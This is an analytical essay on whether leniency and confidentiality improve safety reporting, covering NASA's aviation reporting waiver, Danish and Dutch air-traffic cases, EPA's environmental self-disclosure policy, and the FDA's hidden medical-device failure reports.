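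Bond argued that the waiver had weakened deterrence. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver blocked another 116, just over a quarter of the 440 cases. Bond added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. A pilot who did so could expect to escape punishment for almost any inadvertent mistake.

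John Burton, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that the agency was partly to blame. It had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had filed a report, and if it missed the deadline, the waiver applied automatically. Burton calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed this deadline. If that share applies to Bond's 116 cases, reports to NASA blocked the other 84 or so, which is 19% of the total. In another 40% of cases, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

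Defenders of the waiver also claimed that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement. The figure came from NASA's managers, who studied enquiries that the FAA had sent them in 1978. They found 175 that matched a report on file, compared with about 5,500 reports received in a year. Eisenbraun concludes that the other 97% did not concern violations, but this doesn't follow, because the matches include only incidents that the FAA already knew about. A pilot who reported a violation that nobody else had noticed would be among the 97%. Eisenbraun's description also suggests that the managers examined only a third of the year's enquiries. If the 175 matches came from that third, the full figure would be nearer 10%.

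The waiver had never covered accidents, so nobody could have used it to escape punishment for one. Supporters therefore made an even weaker defence when they pointed out that none of the known abuses had involved an accident, an injury or a death.

The two sides also disagreed about how reporting would change. Bond said that observers or other third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, and he expected them to keep reporting without a waiver. He added that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports identified. The controllers' union answered that its members would hesitate to describe an incident if doing so could implicate a colleague. The head of the pilots' union warned that no pilot would provide details and then let the FAA build a case against him. Bond's plan still prohibited the FAA from using the reports in that way, but the union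 leader's reaction suggests that many pilots would not have trusted the prohibition. A change that formally preserves confidentiality could still reduce reporting if people think their reports are no longer confidential.

Neither side offered any evidence about how carefully pilots flew, and nobody compared their care before and after 1976. Bond reported that enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% while traffic grew, but the drop could mean that the waiver was blocking cases, that the FAA was pursuing fewer, or that pilots were breaking fewer rules.

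### A waiver for people with clean records

The compromise took effect on 1 July 1979. The FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report, so colleagues involved in the same incident had to file their own. Reporters now had to prove that they had sent their reports within ten days. The FAA would also complete its investigation and could record a formal finding that the reporter had broken the rules, even though it imposed no penalty. Anyone with an earlier finding could not use the waiver. In exchange, the FAA added to its regulations its promise not to use the reports as evidence.

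Eisenbraun expected this to discourage reports from people who had used up their waiver but to encourage them from everyone else involved in an incident, who now each needed to file their own. NASA might therefore receive three reports of a near miss where one would previously have protected everybody.

The long-run figures show no collapse in reporting after the change. Reynard counted 297,000 reports in the system's first nineteen years, about 17,000 of them before the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), a conference paper, gives the reporting rate for the late 1990s.

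| Period | Reports to NASA | Who could claim the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | Everyone involved |
| 1976 to 1979 | Just over 5,000 a year | Everyone involved |
| 1979 to about 1995 | Roughly 17,500 a year on average | The reporter, if no earlier finding counted against them |
| 1997 | About 32,000 a year | The reporter, if no finding in the past five years |
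| 2019 | 107,879 | The same |

Narrowing the waiver evidently did not destroy the system, although some of its defenders had feared it would. It is harder to say how far it reduced reporting, because growing traffic and wider awareness of the system among pilots could have raised the number of reports. So could the programmes that airlines later set up, in which the FAA offers pilots limited protection for reporting to their employer. NASA writes that most of these programmes support sharing their data with it. A sixteen-year average could also hide a temporary fall in the second half of 1979. One early sign suggests that multiple reports of the same incident did not quickly make up for any losses. With several accounts of each incident, NASA's analysts should have needed to telephone fewer reporters for more details, but Eisenbraun found that they were still following up 15–17% of reports.

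This is the closest aviation comes to a test of a first-failure waiver, but it is a poor test because the clean-record condition affects only people with a finding against them. The FAA had completed just 324 actions against airline pilots in two years, so even if every one of those pilots had stopped reporting, the total number of reports would hardly have changed. A proper test would compare pilots who had lost the waiver with pilots who still had it, but researchers can't do this because NASA destroys the names to keep reports confidential.

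The condition gives pilots a reason to fight a formal finding even when they face no penalty, as Merrell did, because a finding uses up the waiver. The FAA later softened the rule so that a finding stops counting after five years.

Reynard defends the compromise on political grounds. He reports general agreement that if the FAA had kept the broader waiver, demands for effective enforcement would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. A regulator that expects such demands might prefer a narrower promise that it can keep. The near-miss study suggests why, since it left the FAA with a reputation that helped to sink its next programme, even though that programme also offered a waiver.

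The FAA's 2021 policy closely matches the one Reynard quotes, which also excludes violations that show the person is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA still regards a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude". In 2026, fifty years after the system opened, NASA was still running it and publishing reports from it.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

The effects of confidentiality and punishment are easier to tell apart in Denmark than in the American changes. In 1997 the Danish authorities had to make incident reports public, and the number of reports fell by half. The immediate change was that more people could read the reports. A pilot who feared press coverage, or the reaction of passengers and his employer, had a new reason not to report an incident, whether or not the regulator intended to punish him.

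The 2001 law reversed this and went further. It made reporting compulsory and confidential, and removed punishment for those who reported in time. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, and controllers also reported more cases of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

These increases do not show which part of the law caused them. The duty to report might by itself account for some of the rise, since such a duty also increased reporting in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment. Confidentiality probably accounts for some too, because the fall after 1997 shows how much Danish pilots valued it. A country that copied only the exemption from punishment could not expect the same result.

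The rules did not change in the Dutch case. In December 1998, the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged air traffic controllers. Controllers then reported about half as many incidents as before.

Dangerous events are unlikely to have halved over the same period, so most of the fall in reports must have come from controllers becoming less willing to file them. Fear of prosecution is the natural explanation, but controllers could also have been protesting against the treatment of their colleagues, in which case reporting might recover once their anger had passed. Either way, a single prosecution under existing law had an effect as large as the Danish change in disclosure rules. A regulator's waiver is therefore reliable only if prosecutors are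 willing to respect it, and the regulator usually doesn't control them.

### Whether accidents fell

All these changes affected reporting, but the evidence that they affected harm consists mainly of particular hazards that somebody fixed after a report. Controllers at Las Vegas told a pilot flying at night that he could descend to 3,500 feet, then directed him towards ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. He had to ask three times before anyone told him this. His was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. At Tucson, a controller directed a departing pilot towards a 3,699-foot mountain while holding him at 3,500 feet. The pilot knew the area and turned away, and his report also led the FAA to act.

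These reports were the kind that supporters of leniency hope for. Each hazard lay in a procedure rather than in one person's carelessness, and would have threatened the next pilot too. The system issued 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter, and in 1979 such bulletins got a dangerously slick runway resurfaced and outdated charts corrected. Some of these fixes plausibly prevented crashes. Reynard, who ran the system and so has an interest in the answer, thinks they did, but concedes that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen.

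Accidents are too rare for their totals to show quickly whether legal immunity makes flying safer. The United States had 24 mid-air collisions in 1985, none of them involving an airliner. If a reporting programme prevented one in five, the annual total would fall to about 19, but chance alone moves a total of that size by around 5 in a typical year. A researcher would need roughly eight years of data from before the change and eight from after it for the fall to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Over those sixteen years, aircraft, radar and training would also have changed. Airliner crashes are far rarer, so detecting a similar fall in them would take much longer.

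Counting near misses is a poor substitute for counting collisions, even though near misses are more numerous. According to Moore, the FAA found no statistical correlation between the two. When the FAA studied the reports made under the waiver in 1968, it found that most of the hazardous near misses had happened in crowded airspace around large airports, where aircraft under air traffic control mixed with others flying by sight. The NTSB studied that year's 38 collisions and found that most had instead happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports with no air traffic control. All 71 people killed were in private or other small non-airline aircraft.

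Part of the explanation may be who sends in reports. Eisenbraun notes that even reports from outside the airlines and the military came mostly from professional crews in sophisticated aircraft, so a reporting system collects the least information about amateur pilots. The 1968 reports were still useful despite this bias. A collision near a large airport is rare but can kill a planeload of passengers, and near misses may be the only warning before the first collision.

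Reports can also help show whether a safety change has worked. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions*, an audit for Congress from the late 1980s, describes how the FAA found fewer reported near misses around Los Angeles after redesigning the airspace there. This comparison is more convincing than most because the FAA had changed the airspace, not the incentive to report. It still measures near misses rather than accidents, and GAO found that the FAA had mixed success when it tried to judge other safety measures this way.

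Any benefit depends on somebody reading the reports, which takes money and staff. In 2000, according to a trade newsletter quoted in Get the Flick, NASA was receiving about 35,000 reports a year but could enter only about 30% of them in its database, so its analysts had to choose which to keep. A waiver that doubled the number of reports would have done little for safety if NASA had discarded the extra ones.

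On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Encounters of this kind, between an airliner under air traffic control and an aircraft flying by sight near a busy airport, had dominated the 1968 reports. Investigators found more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and commercial aircraft at Reagan National in roughly the three years before the collision, including 85 that were even closer (Taylor, 2025, *US Lawmakers Grill FAA Over 15,000 Near-Misses Before Fatal DC Crash*).

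The FAA had the data but had not recognised the danger. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reported that seven weeks after the crash, the agency had still not explained who on its staff had seen the figures or whether anyone had discussed changes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said anyone paying attention would have seen the problem. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of his department, said FAA officials "literally wait for a disaster."

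More lenient treatment of pilots or controllers would not obviously have prevented the collision, because the FAA did not lack information. The most direct remedy was to keep helicopters out of the airliners' path. After the crash, the government temporarily banned some helicopter flights around the airport, and Duffy then announced that he would make the ban permanent.

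## Companies that report their own environmental violations

Unlike NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records which companies report their own violations. Since 1995, it has offered to waive penalties for companies that do. Researchers have compared how much facilities polluted after reporting violations with how much similar facilities that did not report polluted over the same period.

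The waiver grew out of complaints from industry. In several well-publicised cases, one involving Coors in Colorado, companies told regulators that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, and received large fines for problems the regulators might never have found. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, some states responded by making companies' internal audits confidential, and others by granting immunity to companies that disclosed what they found. By August 2001, 26 states had laws of one or both kinds. EPA thought these laws too broad and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them. Its own Audit Policy, revised in 2000, is narrower and is only a guideline for EPA staff, so a company that meets every condition still has no enforceable right to the waiver.

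### What a company must do

Suppose an internal audit on 1 March finds that a factory never told the local authorities about its acid tank. EPA's published terms require the company to disclose this in writing within 21 days, by 22 March, and usually to correct it within 60 days, by 30 April. Both periods start when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers gain no time by staying ignorant. The company must also prevent the violation from recurring and cooperate with EPA.

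The disclosure must be voluntary. A company cannot use the policy for a violation it found through legally required monitoring, and it must report the violation before a regulator would probably have discovered it anyway.

A civil penalty usually has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the whole gravity part for a company that meets all nine of its conditions. It waives 75% if the only unmet condition is systematic discovery, for example because an employee noticed the violation by chance. If the acid tank would normally bring a gravity penalty of $100,000 and the company had saved $5,000, the company would owe at most $5,000 after a systematic audit and at most $30,000 after a chance discovery. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, even without systematic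 discovery.

Making a company repay what it saved limits moral hazard when the violation is a failure to spend money. A company that puts off buying a filter gains nothing if it later has to hand over the savings. Repayment works less well for accidents, because a firm repays only if one happens. The careless firm in the earlier worked example saved $0.1m on precautions and had a 10% chance of failing, so having to repay the $0.1m after a failure would cost it only $0.01m on average.

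The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of a court order or settlement. It also excludes companies that committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within the past three years, or as part of a pattern across several facilities within the past five. The rule on repeat violations resembles the FAA's clean-record condition but is easier to satisfy, because unrelated violations do not count.

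### How the policy operates in 2026

Companies now submit almost all civil disclosures through an online portal that EPA opened in December 2015. The portal sorts disclosures into two categories that EPA treats very differently. Category 1 consists mainly of violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell officials about the hazardous chemicals they hold. If a company certifies that a Category 1 violation meets all the conditions, the portal automatically issues a notice that the company owes no penalty, and EPA checks only a sample of these disclosures. Category 1 excludes late reports of chemical releases and violations that saved the company a significant amount of money.

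Everything else goes into Category 2. EPA sends the company a letter acknowledging its disclosure, but does not decide whether the disclosure qualifies unless it later considers enforcement action.

Neither category offers the confidentiality that pilots get from NASA. When EPA was planning the portal, it expected to release disclosures to anyone who made a freedom-of-information request, often before it had resolved the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*. New owners of a facility can avoid penalties for the savings from delayed spending and get more generous treatment of violations found through required monitoring, according to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a legal briefing.

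The main policy still dates from 2000, but EPA's approach to enforcement has changed. In December 2025 Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of its enforcement office, issued a memo that prioritised compliance over what Fish and Walkley's *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (2026) calls "prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement". The memo also promotes self-reporting and audits (Winston & Strawn, *Compliance First*). Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* criticises the memo as vague and points out that it doesn't protect audits from disclosure or change the penalties.

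### What companies disclose

EPA has often cited the number of disclosures as proof that the policy works. To see what companies were disclosing, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations that EPA had pursued through its standard enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the others. The average proposed fine, before any waiver, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

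One company could account for a large share of the reported violations. In 511 of the 600 violations highlighted in a 1998 EPA newsletter, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

These figures show that companies used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations, though a missing report is not always trivial, since firefighters may need to know what is inside a burning warehouse. The comparison also leaves out any company that audits itself, fixes what it finds and tells nobody, which would reduce harm without adding to the disclosures.

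Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the waiver favours paperwork. If EPA waives only the gravity part, a company still pays the rest, so disclosure is worthwhile when

gravity's share of the fine > 1 − the chance of getting caught

If a company has a 20% chance of getting caught, disclosure saves it money on average only when the gravity penalty makes up more than 80% of the fine. Paperwork violations usually meet that threshold because paperwork costs little to complete, so neglecting it saves little. GTE avoided a gravity penalty of $2.38m by disclosing but still owed $52,264 for its savings from not complying, so disclosure made financial sense if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2%. A company that had avoided buying expensive pollution controls would need to expect a much higher chance of getting caught for disclosure to make sense.

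Lawsuits may add to the imbalance. Someone harmed by illegal emissions can have a claim against a company that admits to them, while a corrected reporting failure generally gives nobody grounds to sue. The policy's conditions also contribute, since they exclude violations that were found through required monitoring or caused serious harm. This rules out many emissions violations, including the worst. Companies might also report small violations to distract EPA from large ones, but Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this.

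### Why companies confess

Toffel and Short found in an earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for closer attention. Stretesky, in a 2006 article in *Criminology*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased companies' use of the policy.

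The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. In a 2005 paper, Stretesky and Gabriel compared companies that disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act with companies whose violations regulators had found. This comparison can hide the effect of inspections, because regulators have usually inspected the companies they catch.

Suppose 1,000 plants are breaking the law and inspectors visit half of them. Of the 500 they visit, 50 then confess and inspectors catch another 100. Of the 500 they don't visit, 10 confess. Inspections have made confession five times as likely. A researcher who compares the 60 plants that confessed with the other 940 will see that inspections encourage confession, because inspectors visited 83% of the plants that confessed and 48% of the rest. But a researcher who compares the 60 with only the 100 plants that were caught will wrongly conclude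 that inspections make confession less likely, because inspectors visited all of those 100.

Another difference is that Stretesky studied companies, while Toffel and Short studied individual facilities. An inspection may alarm the managers of one plant without affecting the company's other plants. Stretesky and Gabriel did find more disclosure in industries and regions with high levels of inspection. This result is more informative because those levels depend much less on whether a particular company was caught, and it supports Toffel and Short. If EPA's new approach leads to fewer inspections, it could therefore reduce disclosures even while the agency encourages them.

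### Whether they polluted less afterwards

The best evidence on harm comes from the 2008 study by Toffel and Short. Their sample included 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed a violation. They matched each of these 688 with facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They used difference-in-differences to compare the groups for up to five years after the disclosure.

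They measured harm by the number of one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which 5,582 of the facilities had to report each year. Facilities had averaged 1.7 of these releases a year beforehand.

| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All facilities | Clean record | Earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
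| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

A clean record here means no violation or enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. The evidence that only facilities with clean records improved is weaker than the table suggests. For facilities with earlier violations, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 8%, and the difference between the two groups is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

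Release counts are more convincing evidence than violation counts because facilities must report releases whether or not an inspector visits. If inspectors visit a facility less often, they will record fewer violations there even if nothing has improved. According to Toffel and Short's summary, the published version of the study (2011) found that disclosers complied better as well as polluting less. The release counts are still self-reported, and they measure the number of events rather than the amount released. They also include chemicals from planned clean-ups and natural disasters.

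Other research on the consequences of disclosure mostly concerns hazardous waste. *Should You Turn Yourself In* (Stafford 2007) found that EPA reduced its scrutiny of hazardous waste facilities that had disclosed violations. EPA does not promise this reward, which comes on top of the waiver, and its staff don't all agree that facilities deserve it. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a confession would make her less suspicious of a facility, while another thought that a facility with one mistake probably had more.

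Evidence about auditing itself is less encouraging. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste generators in Michigan. Their study covered a different type of pollution and measured compliance instead of releases, so it does not contradict Toffel and Short. But it suggests that audits may not help everywhere.

### Whether they would have improved anyway

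Companies choose whether to report their violations, and those that do may already be improving. A plant might hire a new environmental manager who orders an audit, discloses the violations it finds and replaces the worn valves. Accidental releases would then fall after the disclosure, but the new manager would have caused both the disclosure and the drop. This selection problem affects every study that compares companies that volunteer with those that don't.

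Toffel and Short's method removes part of it by comparing disclosers with facilities in the same industry that had similar recent records. The method also cancels out lasting differences between facilities, such as location. In the two years before disclosure, releases from the two groups followed statistically indistinguishable trends.

It cannot remove a change that happens at about the same time as the disclosure, like the arrival of the new manager. Matching on past violations also achieves less than it seems to, because inspectors recorded so few. The average facility in the study had 0.64 inspections and 0.03 violations a year. Most facilities therefore matched on having no recorded violations, which could be true of an excellent plant or of a poor one whose problems inspectors had missed. The 20% fall is best read as the improvement that accompanied disclosing and promising to audit,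 and some unknown part of it would have happened anyway.

This hardly matters to a regulator choosing which plants to inspect, who wants to know which ones will have fewer accidents, whatever the reason. Toffel and Short designed their study mainly to answer that question, and it gives reasonable support for inspecting self-reporting plants with clean records less often.

Comparing facilities that reported violations with those that stayed silent cannot show whether the waiver made industry more careful or less, because the policy was available to both groups nationwide. If moral hazard led managers everywhere to cut back on maintenance, releases would rise in both groups and the comparison would miss the increase. Comparing states with and without their own immunity laws would be a better test, provided that the states had not passed those laws in response to trends in pollution.

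### Disclosures that nobody checked

EPA can apply the exclusions for serious harm only if someone reads the disclosures. In June 2022, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022), the agency's internal watchdog, concluded that EPA could not be sure of spotting disclosures that involved crimes or imminent hazards. EPA was receiving more than 540 disclosures a year, but five of its ten regional offices did not screen Category 2 disclosures, according to Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022). The office covering much of the Midwest had no staff assigned to screening and no access to the system.

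A company could therefore benefit from the policy without qualifying for it. If it submitted its disclosure, received the automatic acknowledgement and certified that it had met the conditions, it would pay nothing as long as nobody at EPA reviewed the case. EPA would not have formally waived the penalty and could still impose one later.

The inspector general found a disclosure about a hazardous release that had forced the surrounding community to evacuate. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* notes that this would probably have made the disclosure ineligible for a waiver. The inspector general accepted that such cases were rare, and EPA had said that it refused waivers because of serious harm or danger in only a small percentage of cases. But an agency that doesn't screen its disclosures will refuse few waivers even if many disclosures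 are ineligible, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

EPA accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to train its staff by the end of September 2022 and, within another year, to write national screening guidance and begin measuring how well the system worked.

### Leniency for companies and for individuals

Leniency for companies has to reward searching for violations as well as reporting them, whereas pilots rarely need to search for their own mistakes. EPA's policy waives the last 25% of the gravity penalty only for companies that searched systematically. On a $100,000 gravity penalty, that saves $25,000, which might pay for a review of a factory's paperwork but not for testing every pipe. Companies also choose where to search, so they can focus on violations they are willing to admit.

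Toffel and Short suggest admitting only companies with good records to self-reporting programmes, because those companies improved after disclosing violations. The Audit Policy bars only companies that repeat a similar violation. A stricter rule would direct leniency to the companies most likely to deserve it, but it would also give companies with the worst records less reason to report their violations, which may be the most dangerous.

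## Device failures reported to the US regulator but hidden from the public

From 1999 to 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device makers report failures in bulk, and it kept those reports out of its public database. The stated purpose of the programme, called Alternative Summary Reporting, was to cut paperwork. The programme did not waive penalties, but it kept failures from doctors, patients and lawyers, so it shows what can happen when only the regulator sees the reports.

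### What manufacturers must report

Since 1984 the FDA has required manufacturers to file a separate report for each reportable event. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* describes these as cases where a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause harm if it happened again, so near misses count too. Manufacturers have 30 days to report after learning of an event, or five working days for certain high-risk events. Hospitals and importers must also report, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily, but manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

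The reports normally go into MAUDE, a database that anyone can search by device or manufacturer. Unlike pilots, who can choose whether to report to NASA and stay anonymous if they do, device makers must report and are identified.

### Spreadsheets in place of public reports

KFF Health News' 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, made the programme widely known. In it, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, described how the programme began. After scandals over under-reporting led to criminal penalties for device companies, about 15 FDA reviewers began receiving thousands of reports a month. Many were so alike that Kessler called reading them individually "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies with an exemption send a spreadsheet, usually every quarter, instead of individual reports, so that reviewers could look for new problems and sudden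 increases.

The FDA told makers of 12 types of device about the programme in 1997 and received the first summaries in late 1999. By June 2019 the programme covered 102 product types and had collected 5.8 million reports, according to Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). Over the same period, the public database, MAUDE, received 8.2 million reports covering 4,102 product types, so the public could see fewer than six in ten of the reports that the FDA held. The FDA puts the number of hidden reports slightly higher, at more than 6 million.

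Secrecy seems to have been a by-product of the programme. The FDA said it did not publish the spreadsheets because their format was incompatible with MAUDE, and Kessler recalled that the list of exempted devices was public at first. But by 2019 even Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, had never heard of it. From 2017 the FDA required companies to post a companion entry in MAUDE giving the number of events in each summary. Anyone who wanted the details had to file a freedom-of-information request, which could take up to two years.

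The programme was supposed to cover familiar problems, and its rules excluded deaths and some serious injuries. But Galasso and Luo classify 39% of the hidden reports as involving injury or death, compared with about 36% of the reports in MAUDE. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who read some of the files after their release, found reports of ruptured implants and implants that had moved inside patients' bodies.

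### The surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals the cut edges with staples. If it cuts a major blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death. Kessler said that staplers were an easy choice for the programme because they malfunctioned so often. In the first 28 months, their makers sent the FDA more than 5,100 hidden reports. An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, published that figure in a surgical journal in 2004, but few surgeons seem to have noticed it.

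Some years later Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and, he said, "there was nothing". He then surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He published the results in 2013, still unaware that stapler makers had an exemption.

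KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* gives totals that the FDA prepared for its advisers in 2019. The totals combine staplers and staples, which MAUDE lists separately.

| Period | Devices counted | Public reports | Hidden reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Staplers | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| 2011 to 2018 | Staplers and staples | Fewer than 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

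The two rows look inconsistent, because 84 public reports a year would add up to far fewer than 54,000. Companies must have filed most of their public reports under "staples". Experts told KFF Health News that the two labels described the same problem, but a surgeon who searched only for staplers would have missed nearly all the reports. Ending the exemption did not fix this. In 2018 MAUDE received 79 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while Medtronic, the market leader, filed 11,000 about staples.

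MAUDE listed more than 400 deaths from 2011 onwards, so surgeons could learn that staplers sometimes killed people, but not how often they failed without killing anyone or how brands compared. Medtronic said it had used exemptions for staplers until July 2017, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not used them. The public record therefore understated Medtronic's failures relative to Ethicon's. A consultant to device makers said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to win over a doctor.

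April Strange, aged 33, bled to death in 2013 during an operation to remove a benign growth from her liver. Her surgeon testified that the stapler had malfunctioned. Somebody threw the stapler away afterwards, and the manufacturer, Covidien, now part of Medtronic, argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect, but agreed to settle the family's claims for $250,000. Thousands of reports of similar malfunctions might have made the surgeon more wary of the stapler if they had been public, though they would not have proved what went wrong in this case.

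In February 2019, the FDA stopped allowing manufacturers to file hidden reports on surgical staplers. KFF Health News published its investigation in March, and that month the FDA wrote to doctors, acknowledging that it had received many more malfunction reports than it had published. In May, an advisory panel recommended moving staplers out of the lowest-risk class, which also included tongue depressors. In June, the FDA revoked the last exemptions and released the old reports. It reclassified staplers in October 2021 and issued new guidance on using them safely.

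Publicity probably hastened these changes, although the FDA had already begun winding the programme down in 2017. The agency had held the stapler reports for almost two decades without reclassifying the device. It is harder to establish whether the changes made patients safer. The number of public reports is not a good measure of safety here, because it was bound to rise once companies could no longer report failures out of public view.

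### Whether secrecy encouraged reporting

A company might report failures more willingly if customers and lawyers will never see the reports. As in the earlier worked example, the threat of lawsuits can keep a company silent even when the regulator waives the whole penalty.

The stapler figures offer little sign that companies needed this encouragement to report. Medtronic publicly reported about 1,000 staple malfunctions and injuries in 2015. After its exemption ended, the number rose to 11,000 in 2018, an increase roughly equal to the number of hidden stapler reports in 2016. The company seems to have kept reporting failures once the reports became public. The figures cover only one company and come from different years, but they suggest that companies can continue to comply with a legal duty to report when their reports are public.

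Galasso and Luo found that the companies using the hidden channel were mostly those the FDA had told about it in the 1990s. Industry insiders told the researchers that companies valued the channel for saving work and seldom used it to hide serious incidents. Consistent with this, companies sent fewer reports through the channel when more of their events were serious. But the programme's rules also limited its use for serious events, so this pattern is weak evidence of why companies used it.

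Making the reports public has not ensured that companies file them on time. Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies filed 71% of them on time and 13.6% late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates, according to MedTech Dive. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*). The researchers could not determine why. The study covers only the period after the programme ended, so it cannot show whether publicity made companies slower.

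The manufacturer Becton Dickinson said its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If that is right, some reports were late because the company went back and searched for failures it had missed. Fining every late report would discourage such searches.

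### Public reports and lawsuits

Because the FDA published some reports and hid others, Galasso and Luo (2026) could examine whether publication affected litigation. Plaintiffs' lawyers search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for clusters of injuries to help them choose companies to sue and find clients. The study, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, covers 45 leading device companies and 2,089 product types from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the companies faced large federal lawsuits, which together included 215,483 individual cases.

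The 2024 working paper compares each company with itself over time within the same product type. With an extra 1,000 public reports in a year, the chance that the company was in litigation over that product was 0.4 percentage points higher, a large increase given that the average chance was also 0.4%. An extra 1,000 hidden reports was associated with no increase. The result held when the analysis excluded the 12 original product types, whose problems lawyers might already have known about, and accounted for recalls.

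This is good evidence that lawyers respond to reports they can read, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison matches reports with litigation in the same year, and lawsuits may have led to some of those reports, because lawyers can file reports and manufacturers report injuries they learn about from lawsuits. Hidden reports may also have concerned more familiar problems, which would interest lawyers less even if the reports were public.

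### What lawsuits did to new devices

Galasso and Luo then asked whether lawsuits slowed the introduction of new devices. In years without litigation, companies had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA to sell at least one new device in the product types that attracted lawsuits. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. The chance returned to its earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended. Other companies selling the same type of product also applied less often. Applications for other product types did not decline, and companies did not patent less.

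The economists used a form of difference-in-differences. The companies' filings showed no unusual trend before the lawsuits began, and the fall appears under many specifications. However, only 28 product types had any litigation, and when the economists controlled for changes affecting each company's most closely related products, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 points and was only weakly significant.

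The researchers also tried to rule out that something else, such as bad press, caused both the lawsuits and the drop in filings. They used the hidden reports as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the chance of a lawsuit but should not otherwise affect the company's product plans. Lawsuits were again associated with fewer filings. But the estimated fall in the probability of filing was 353 percentage points in one version and 109 in another, and a probability cannot fall by more than 100. An estimate based on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected some devices from lawsuits, has the same problem. These results are evidence that lawsuits reduce filings, but they are almost no help in estimating by how much.

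Another problem with the instrument is that secrecy could affect product plans directly, although the method assumes it doesn't. Hiding reports from surgeons might keep an old device selling well, which would give its maker less reason to replace it whether or not anyone sued.

Companies may delay new devices because a redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise caution about redesigns during litigation, and that filings stay low until a case ends. The median case takes about seven years, so patients could spend that long with the older device even if its replacement would have been safer.

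### Whether the devices became safer

Devices that companies introduced during litigation had roughly 60% fewer reports than devices they had introduced beforehand, and about 75% fewer reports of death or injury. The share of reports that involved death or injury was 21 percentage points lower. Devices introduced after litigation had more than 90% fewer reports, both overall and of death or injury.

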